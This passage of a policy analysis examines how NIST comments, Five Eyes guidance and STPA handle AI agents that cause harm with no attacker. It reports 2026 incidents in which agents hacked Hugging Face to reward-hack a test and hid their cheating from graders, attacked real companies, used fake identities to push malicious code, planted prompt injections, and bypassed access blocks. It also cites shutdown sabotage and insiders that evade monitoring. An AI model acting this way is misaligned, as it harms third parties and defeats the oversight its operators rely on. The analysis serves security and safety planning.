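Anthropic then addressed NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which comes from a 2014 statute and covers events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". An agent that uses a permission its owner gave it arguably has that authority. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also told NIST that the definition does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

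The point about authority is strong, and it would apply to the uptime agent, which had permission to change the settings. Anthropic also claims that its examples fall outside the three protected properties, but this is true of only some of them. In one example, an agent was told to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wanted to delete only the messages that met both conditions, but the agent deleted everything that met either. Wrongly destroyed email is an ordinary loss of integrity and availability. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. Anthropic says this is not a breach of confidentiality in the technical sense, because the agent was allowed to read every document. An employee whose salary was revealed would probably disagree, since the agent obtained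 information that the bar was meant to protect. The salary case might also fall under the statute's second branch, which covers violations of security policy and which Anthropic does not discuss.

Anthropic asked NIST for terms precise enough for people to describe such failures and compare them across systems. It did not ask for a test that would settle each case, and it conceded that whether an action counts as a failure often depends on the setting, what the user meant and what happened afterwards.

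### Unreliable agents and scheming agents

The other replies that discussed uncompromised models were about very different agents. Researchers at Princeton University were worried about unreliability. CAISI's definition covers any behaviour, but its examples are about objectives, and the researchers wanted to add agents that are merely erratic. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They measured whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes in wording, predicts when it is likely to fail, and has only minor failures. Accuracy had risen steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability had improved only marginally, and larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways of approaching a task. Those models are now about a year old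 or more, so the scores are a poor indication of how reliable current agents are, but the same method could be used to test any agent.

The researchers proposed borrowing from engineers of aircraft, reactors and cars, who plan for failures that nobody intends. One automotive standard covers cases in which every component works as designed and the car still does something unsafe. That describes version (c) better than anything in the attack catalogues. The researchers sometimes stretch the word "security", though. If an airline's agent approves a refund on only three attempts out of five, they call this a security vulnerability because the agent is enforcing a policy inconsistently. The airline has a real problem, but it is not obvious that anyone has exposed, altered or blocked access to information. Another of their examples, deleting a production database, is plainly a security problem.

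*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, warns of a "synthetic insider threat". This is an agent with properly granted access that consistently pursues a misaligned objective from inside the organisation. Its logins are valid, so the outer defences don't stop it, and it has no colleagues to notice strange behaviour. It can collect data and credentials a little at a time, through steps that are each within the rules. Mallah argues that the skill that lets an agent navigate a complicated organisation would also let it work out how the organisation monitors it.

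Much of this applies NIST's old category of the privileged insider to a model instead of a person. Mallah wanted evaluators to look for the corresponding signs, such as an agent gathering more access than its task needs, shaping what its supervisors see, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, he also asked for long periods of covert observation under realistic conditions. His general principle was that organisations should treat advanced agents as "untrusted by default".

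The evidence for the synthetic insider came mostly from laboratories. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Such results show that a model can behave this way, which is enough to justify looking for the behaviour. But they are weak evidence of how often agents do it in offices, and they don't support Mallah's claim that guidelines must treat it as "a baseline, not a tail scenario".

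The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, took a position between these two. Its *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) divides model-level security into robustness, which keeps outsiders from taking over an agent, and alignment, whose failures "can produce compromised agents absent any outside influence". It covers both under the question where CAISI had mentioned only prompt injection.

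Hayum and colleagues use "compromised" differently from CAISI. They call an agent "compromised" if it can no longer be trusted, even when nobody has tampered with it, whereas CAISI calls a model "uncompromised" if nobody has tampered with it, however badly it behaves. Two organisations could therefore report the same incident under opposite labels, a small example of the missing vocabulary that Anthropic complained about.

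Hayum and colleagues also disagree with Mallah on a more important question, whether anyone would notice. They say that detecting a trusted agent that has been hijacked, misused or become misaligned is "likely feasible", because it may suddenly demand more resources or read data unrelated to its job. Mallah's insider moves slowly and breaks no rules, so it would show neither sign. Both could be right about different agents. The uptime agent hides nothing, but changing one setting causes no spike in traffic, so an alarm tuned to unusual volumes of data would miss it. Hayum and colleagues proposed a shared catalogue of anomalous agent behaviour, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK. Unlike ATT&CK, it would start from what the agent does, so an entry would not need an adversary.

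They add a caution that weighs against treating the model itself as a threat source. They write that "agent security risk is not an inherent property of the model", since two agents built on the same model can pose very different dangers depending on their permissions, inputs and supervision. For example, the model that turned off updates would have been harmless if it had had access only to a calculator.

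### The case for concentrating on attackers

Several industry bodies and security think tanks focus on attacks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition lists prompt injection, goal manipulation, data poisoning, token manipulation, model extraction and excessive privilege. All of these except excessive privilege need an attacker. The coalition sees agents as an evolution of existing technology and wants NIST to build on standards it already has.

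The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) framed the new dangers as backdoors and prompt injection, and cited evidence from outside the laboratory. A security company had examined about 10,700 add-on "skills" for agents in one open marketplace and found that 824, or roughly one in thirteen, were unauthorised or harmful. An agency with a limited budget could reasonably start with these threats. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Hayum and colleagues mention an agent that misunderstood an instruction and wiped a user's hard drive. But in March 2026 the replies contained no evidence of such harm on a scale comparable to the 824 skills.

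Trade associations were more concerned about the form of any guidance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. It listed "multi-agent dynamics", which can go wrong with no attacker present, as a threat alongside indirect prompt injection. Most of the associations asked for voluntary guidance. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that such guidance stays voluntary, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care. If they are right, companies have a good reason to prefer narrow threat categories, because they can test whether an agent obeys planted text but cannot easily show that it will never take a permitted but unwelcome action. Anthropic had admitted that no definition can settle in advance which permitted actions are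 unwelcome.

Another argument for leaving the cause aside is practical. The controls that respondents recommended most often were minimal permissions, isolation and supervision while the agent runs, which limit the damage from any source. But as with OWASP's entry on excessive agency, cutting permissions does little when an agent needs the permission it misuses, such as the one that sends messages through calendar invitations. Addressing that misuse requires someone to consider what the agent might do with a permission it should have, and they would have no reason to do so if they were working from a list of attackers.

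The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) shows how easily the two causes can be conflated. The forum, an industry-supported body whose members develop advanced models, lists "rogue action" first among its four concerns and defines it as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, which is broad enough to include version (c). But the only driver it names under that heading is prompt injection, which it calls a core driver. The forum did ask for research on reliability in high-stakes uses, which would help whatever the cause.

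### After the replies

NIST's workshop on AI incidents, held on 14 May 2026, drew more than 400 participants. NIST attributes the workshop to a federal directive, so the comments may have had little to do with it. NIST's list of future work from the workshop includes an update of SP 800-61, the incident response guide that Anthropic and Microsoft had criticised. An update would let NIST add incidents that do not begin with "an attacker". The words "without lawful authority" are harder to change because they come from the statute, which only Congress can amend.

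## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

Less than two months after CAISI stopped taking comments, six government agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which covers both attacks and misbehaviour by the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and NSA from the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres (NCSCs) of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

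The agencies mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The rest of the document is for organisations that go beyond this advice. It sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Category | What it covers | Scenario | How the harm starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with more access than they need | Someone takes over a tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments | Attacker |
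| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permission checks, poor separation between systems | Someone takes over a scheduling component and reaches customer accounts | Attacker |
| Behaviour | Agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable | A malicious insider gets an update agent to delete firewall logs | Attacker |
| Structural | Failures that spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep replanning until resources run short, then pick a "malicious or misconfigured" tool | Design flaw, perhaps followed by an attacker |
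| Accountability | Actions that are hard to trace or explain | Several agents handle a payment, it goes wrong, and nobody can tell which agent caused the error | No attacker mentioned |

The behaviour scenario has an attacker, which is odd because most of the text in that category is about agents that go wrong without one.

### The four kinds of behaviour risk

The agencies divide behaviour risks under four headings, and only the last requires an attacker.

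The first, "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", includes specification gaming, which the guidance illustrates with the uptime example. It also includes misunderstanding and over-optimisation, where an agent takes a reasonable goal to an extreme because nobody has enforced a limit. For example, an agent told to free up space on a shared drive might delete a colleague's drafts because it wrongly counted them as "old files". Another might understand the instruction but keep deleting until the drive was almost empty.

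"Deceptive behaviour" covers actions that "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", so the definition doesn't depend on what the agent intends. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, and link this to designers optimising agents to do well on key tests. They also say that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, but don't name any. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. It might also find a vulnerability and conceal it, which should worry any company that uses agents to check its own software for vulnerabilities.

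Under "emergent capabilities and unpredictable behaviour", the agencies describe agents that can do things their designers did not plan for. An agent may combine tools in an unforeseen order and turn a small error into a large one, or several agents may affect one another in ways that make the system unstable. Such behaviour makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment.

The remaining heading, "malicious exploitation and behaviour", covers prompt injection, data poisoning and other familiar attacks. When NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it summarised behaviour risks as goal misalignment, specification gaming, deceptive behaviour and emergent capabilities, and left out malicious exploitation. At least one of the six agencies therefore seems to have seen the category as mainly about the agent. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* also illustrated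 the category with the uptime agent instead of the malicious insider.

### Threats, rogue agents and insiders

The agencies use narrower wording in their statement of scope, where they say they consider "threats to and vulnerabilities within" agentic systems, as well as "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". Here they use "threats" for things that happen to an agent and "risks" for what the agent does, without naming a source for those risks. They are not perfectly consistent, since they also mention "emerging and future agentic AI threats", which could mean threats to agents or from them.

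The behaviour scenario has a similar emphasis. A company gives its update agent permission to write to files across its devices. An insider from outside the IT team asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Since the agent did what it was asked, the main problem is that it accepted an order from someone with no right to give it. The agencies list this under privilege risks as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a person with few permissions gets a trusted agent to use its own permissions for them. A scenario for the first three behaviour headings would not need the insider. For example, the same agent might find too little disk space for the patch and delete the logs to make room.

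The guidance lists "rogue agents" under structural risks and uses the term only for agents that an attacker has taken over. It starts from "a single compromised agent" and lists ways of compromising it, such as tampering with the supply chain or stealing credentials. OWASP's entry of the same name also includes agents that misbehave unprompted. The agencies also limit "insider threat" to a compromised agent that a malicious actor exploits to steal data or disable defences. Mallah had used almost the same term two months earlier for an agent that nobody had compromised.

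The agencies warn that "malicious or compromised agents" could use tools to smuggle data out. The "or" suggests that an agent can be malicious without an attacker having compromised it. But the phrase may refer to malicious agents that attackers publish under names resembling legitimate ones, which the agencies also describe.

This wording affects the planning advice. For threat modelling, the agencies recommend the lists from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, though ATLAS covers only attackers. They admit that existing lists have gaps, but the gaps they mention are "attack vectors unique to agentic AI". They also tell organisations to prepare procedures for recovering from "agent compromise". If the uptime agent had turned off updates with no attacker involved, a company with only those procedures would start by looking for an intruder.

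### Testing and monitoring an uncompromised agent

The agencies' advice on testing and monitoring covers the model much better. They tell developers to test for specification gaming and to include security constraints alongside performance goals. For the uptime agent, a developer could simulate a server for thirty days. If the score is uptime alone, an agent that blocks updates gets 100 points and one that allows a ten-minute restart gets about 99.98. If the developer also deducts 0.01 points for each day that a security update is overdue, blocking updates becomes the worse choice after three days. This works only for constraints that the developer has thought of, so an agent that passed could still delete the backups if the score had no penalty for that.

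Operators should also monitor for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This could catch an agent that was meant to install patches but has started collecting passwords. The comparison would miss the uptime agent, because its objective that night was the one the company had approved.

Several measures guard against an agent giving a false account of itself. The agencies recommend comparing what an agent says it intends with what it does, using independent monitors to check its reports against system logs, and isolating agents so they cannot write to those logs. They also want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. These measures help whether the agent is itself deceptive or an attacker has taken it over.

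The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code". This would detect software that had been swapped after the company approved it. But the uptime agent would pass in all three versions, because planted text does not change the code, the backdoor was already in the model when the company bought it, and in version (c) nobody changed anything.

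### How STPA works

Near the end of the document, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers developed to prevent accidents and that has a security extension called STPA-Sec. STPA does not require the analyst to begin with an attacker. The agencies recommend it on the grounds that the security risks of agents often come from interactions between components, not from isolated flaws.

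Accidents can happen even when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On a ferry, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them as designed, although no one was stealing them. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

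STPA treats safety as a problem of control, whereas older methods of safety analysis start with a part that might fail and trace the consequences. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the results. Harm can follow if the commands are wrong, late or missing, and poor feedback is a common cause.

A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to mention specific causes in either at these early stages, and describe hazards as inherently unsafe "regardless of the cause".

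Here are the four steps of STPA, applied to the uptime agent.

| Step | Result for the uptime agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Define losses and hazards, and turn each hazard into a constraint | Loss: customer data leaks. Hazard: the server runs with known vulnerabilities. Constraint: the server must receive security updates on time. |
| 2. Draw the control structure | The administrator gives the agent a goal, and the agent changes the server's settings. The server reports its uptime to both. Nothing reports missing updates. |
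| 3. Find unsafe control actions | The agent turns off updates or keeps postponing the restart. The administrator does not turn updates back on, or does so too late. |
| 4. Find scenarios that explain those actions | Someone planted text on a web page. The model has a backdoor. The goal rewards avoiding restarts. The administrator sees only a report of 100 per cent uptime. |

The source of the harm does not matter until step 4, where the three versions of the example appear as different explanations of the same action. By then the analyst already knows that the agent should not be able to turn off updates and that somebody needs a report when updates are missing. The company can fix both problems without estimating which version is most likely. With NIST's 2012 forms, by contrast, an assessor has to decide whether the source is an adversary before choosing a form.

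An analyst can therefore complete all four steps without an adversary. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists the causes that STPA can help anticipate: software and automation, human error or confusion, design errors, flawed assumptions, missing requirements, and interactions between systems. Version (c) is a fairly clear case of a missing requirement, since nobody had told the agent that the server needed its updates.

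STPA-Sec uses the same first three steps as STPA and adds deliberate acts to the scenarios in the fourth. For the uptime agent, it would add the planted text and the backdoor to the explanations that ordinary STPA finds. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013), to which the agencies refer readers, presents STPA-Sec as an addition to traditional security methods. Young and Leveson wanted analysts to focus less on threats as the immediate cause of a loss and more on how the system became vulnerable. The agencies recommend using STPA for safety and security together, and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents.

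The British NCSC already knew this approach well. Leveson and Thomas thank members of the agency for comments on the handbook. In slides for its *Safety v Security Workshop* (2019), the NCSC presented STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, as a way to bring safety and security risk management together.

### STPA applied to AI agents

Researchers have already used STPA to find harms that involve no attacker in agents much like those the agencies describe. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment when it emails the user's colleagues about the change.

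Doshi and colleagues began with what each person affected would want from the agent. The user wants privacy, and the user's coworkers want to know promptly when a meeting moves. The researchers turned these wants into two requirements precise enough for software outside the agent to enforce. The first keeps the user's private data from reaching the email tool unless the user agrees. The second requires an email to every attendee after each change to an event.

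They then built a formal model of the system and used a program to search every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The first rule would also stop a leak caused by planted text, because it depends on what the data is and where it is going, not on why the agent sent it. But they tested a model of the system, not a working product, and the rule depends on correct labels. If the appointment were labeled "public", the agent could still email it to everyone.

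Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a more dangerous setting, in which an AI developer lets a coding agent change its own codebase. One hazard was that the company's safeguards no longer matched what the model could do. One unsafe control action was ordering the agent to stop after it had already produced something harmful. The order might be late because the company's approval procedure was slow or a warning was stuck in a queue. A company could fix both problems without knowing why the agent had misbehaved.

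They acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They decided not to rank their hazards because the public record does not support estimates of severity or likelihood. This is a serious limitation for a security team, which has to decide what to fix first. A team using STPA still needs evidence about how often agents misbehave.

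STPA also does not directly measure how hard an agent would try to get around a safeguard, such as a lock on the update setting. An analyst can add such scenarios but has to think of them first. Tests are a better way to find out, and the agencies recommend regularly testing whether agents can bypass safeguards.

### Why the agencies keep AI security inside cyber security

The agencies advise organisations to deal with AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" that run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other computers. They also expect AI risks to become harder to separate from other security risks as organisations build AI into more of their work. Existing frameworks already include proven methods, such as controlling access, monitoring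 systems, preparing for incidents and using several safeguards in case one fails.

This is a good argument about who should operate the controls. A company's security team can already revoke an agent's credentials and read its logs, while a new AI department would have to ask for help or duplicate those systems. Leaving the controls with the security team also avoids a gap between two teams when nobody yet knows whether an agent has been hijacked.

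The argument for using existing frameworks is weaker when deciding which threats to plan for. Agents and ordinary servers share "many of the same threats", such as stolen credentials and malicious software, but an ordinary server does not turn off its own updates to meet a target. The agencies also say that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents. An organisation that adds agents to an existing framework keeps that framework's list of threat sources, and if the list comes from NIST's 2012 guide, it has no obvious place for version (c). The agencies' advice would work better if they also told organisations to add the agent to the list.

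The British NCSC has since used broader language. In its own summary in May, it asked for incident plans that cover "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A company with such a plan would be better prepared for version (c) than one that planned only for "agent compromise".

Events that summer gave the agencies more reason to consider the agent itself as a threat source. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) repeated the advice on careful adoption in response to "latest events". ASD later applied the guidance to a gym-booking case. On 4 August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, spoke of AI models "carrying out unsanctioned actions" on the open internet, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier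 AI behaviour*.

The NCSC followed this on 20 August with interim advice on limiting both unintended and malicious activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports a warning that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape a sandbox. The NCSC was still working on formal guidance.

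## Incidents of 2026 in which no attacker was involved

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of five cases in which AI agents broke into, altered or attacked real systems that nobody had told them to touch. In three cases, the agents were being tested on their hacking skills and acted outside the test. In the other two, they had ordinary tasks: booking a gym class and researching medical spending. None of the published accounts mentions a human attacker, a backdoor or planted text. All five happened before the US government defined a category for such events in October, and officials described them in different terms.

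The uptime agent's reason for turning off updates is clear because the example is invented. A real incident usually has three possible explanations: the model in effect pursued a goal its developer did not intend, the instruction was ambiguous, or the agent had wider access than anyone meant to give it. More than one can be true. Wide access explains how an agent could reach a system but not why it did, and a vague instruction may cause harm only with particular models. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator can rerun the task many times, changing only the wording, the access or the model.

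### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where AI researchers share models and datasets. On 16 July it announced a break-in. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably the intruders.

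OpenAI published its full account on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had left out the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full ability. It meant the test to stay in a sandbox cut off from the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went there to get them.

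Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions. The company found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently related to test material, but that no unauthorised change to its software had shipped. At OpenAI, heavy agent traffic had knocked out an internal software service on 4 July, and the company later had to rebuild a compromised cluster.

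There is good evidence that the models were in effect pursuing an unintended goal, getting a high score by any available route. OpenAI describes the behaviour as reward hacking, a form of specification gaming in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. During training, some agents had earned reward by copying a hidden answer or tampering with the systems around them, and out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run. The models also sometimes altered their outputs or message logs to hide the cheating from the automatic grader, which an agent that had merely misread an ambiguous instruction would have no reason to do.

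The tasks made things worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on a message board that the agents had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Instructions may also matter. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. But that comparison changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the instructions. Unintentionally wide access explains the least here, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

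OpenAI also lists messages between agents as a cause, since some agents departed from their task after reading what others had written. This resembles prompt injection, except that no attacker wrote the text. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) likewise describes a hack that the agents coordinated among themselves over several days. The three worked at OpenAI's offices over six days on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

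OpenAI may have responded more slowly because no attacker was involved, as it would probably not have given an outsider scanning the same network the benefit of the doubt. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that an internal service had been compromised at administrator level and took it offline, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were on the public internet a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

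The Australian Signals Directorate responded on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. ASD (2026) said the models "took actions beyond their intended testing environment" to obtain the solution to the test. It gave the behaviour no label of its own and referred to the episode as "testing conducted by OpenAI". It also listed "unintended or deceptive behaviour" and prompt injection among the risks of agents, and warned organisations not to assume that agents will always behave as intended.

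### Claude models that were told they were offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. The prompt said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

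| Model | What it reached | What it did when the targets began to look real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, one of them at a security company, whose credentials it then used | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
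| Internal research model (one run) | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, or tried to. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In all six runs, the models clearly had wider access than intended and did not have to break out of anything. The instruction falsely described everything in reach as simulated and set no limits on where to look for the flag. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company's website. A model that attacks a real company because its operator told it the targets were simulated is acting on bad information, which fits NIST's accidental type of threat source fairly well.

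That explanation covers only part of what happened. The written reasoning in all four Opus 4.7 runs identified the company as real, but in two of them it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this objection, partly because it took the systems' calendar date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

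On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model) and said it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still blames operational security but also blames two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, where a model interprets new evidence to keep an earlier belief. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

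To test whether flawed training could produce such behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model attacked fictional outside companies and tried to get round safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. So rewarding cheating can cause behaviour like this, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did so in the six runs. Anthropic was still rerunning the models with small changes to the environment to find out whether they had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

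It has meanwhile asked outside testers to write limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An order still applies when a misconfigured network makes the description false, as happened in this case.

### Unsanctioned actions in the UK's tests

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks, where the agent's task was typically to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately left the agents with internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

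In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

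One agent planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI systems might read and obey them. This prompt injection would have looked like version (a) of the uptime example to anyone whose coding assistant picked it up, but no person had written the text or asked for it.

AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, though a few had limited effects and GitHub confirmed that some had broken its terms of service. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert human.

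The agents had exactly the access AISI intended, including internet access that AISI expected them to use to download tools, so accidental access can't explain their behavior. The instructions were a more likely contributor. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

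Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If all the models had roughly the same instructions and access, these differences point to a cause in the models themselves. However, the figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The faulty prompts may also have been spread unevenly between the models.

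AISI says that the agents acted "to complete the task" and that deception emerged as a by-product. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that mistook the maintainer for a character in an exercise would need a better description of its surroundings, while one that knew the maintainer was real and carried on would need different training.

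AISI, reporting on its own test, called the action "unsanctioned", as did the NCSC's chief technology officer on 4 August, the day the report came out. The word means only that nobody approved the action and does not specify the cause. Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), uses the more pointed label "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted. AISI also grouped its findings with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authorised scope as well as from people misusing them.

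### The gym-booking agent

In all three hacking tests, the developers' usual safeguards were off and the agents had been told to break into something. AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Six days later, on 10 August, ABC News in Australia reported a much smaller case from everyday life.

A customer asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The known harm was one person's lost place in a queue, but in security terms the incident was still a loss of integrity, because the assistant had improperly altered the gym's records.

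The next day, ASD (2026) gave the incident the clearest official label that any of the five cases received. It said the incident highlighted the "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" risks in the Five Eyes guidance of May, and mentioned specification gaming in particular. That puts the case under the same heading as the uptime agent.

The label describes the result better than the cause. ASD added that ambiguous instructions, over-optimisation, poorly enforced boundaries and an ability to exploit software weaknesses can all raise the risk, but did not say which of these mattered in this incident. It reported that the user "didn't explicitly approve" the removal, but not what the user had asked for. An instruction such as "Get me into the class whatever it takes" would be a large part of the problem, whereas the model would deserve more of the blame if the user had simply asked it to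 book a class. The booking system evidently also let a customer's assistant take actions that no customer should be able to take. ASD accordingly advised people to review what their agents do and businesses to check their online services for vulnerabilities.

### The Medicare statistics portal

When ASD commented on the gym, an OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government system, but the government did not yet know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which ran without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance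 scheme.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or set up continuing access. The agent compromised both confidentiality and integrity, but the damage seems to have been slight.

The task explains the agent's behavior less well here than in the hacking tests, because researching medical spending does not involve breaking into anything. The instruction may not have said to use only public data, which could explain why the agent looked for other files, but it explains what followed less well. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, describes the agent as bypassing repeated access blocks, and a block is a fairly clear sign that something is off limits. The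 agent also changed targets after its first failure, which resembles what NIST calls threat shifting, a term its guide reserves for adversaries.

On that evidence, a learned habit of treating obstacles as part of the task seems more likely than a misunderstanding. OpenAI found such a habit in the models that reached Hugging Face, but that doesn't prove it caused this incident. The passages of OpenAI's notice that Information Age quotes don't include the agent's exact instructions or its reasoning, and an investigator would need both. The agent may also have had wider access than intended, since a research agent needs to read websites but not to run commands on them.

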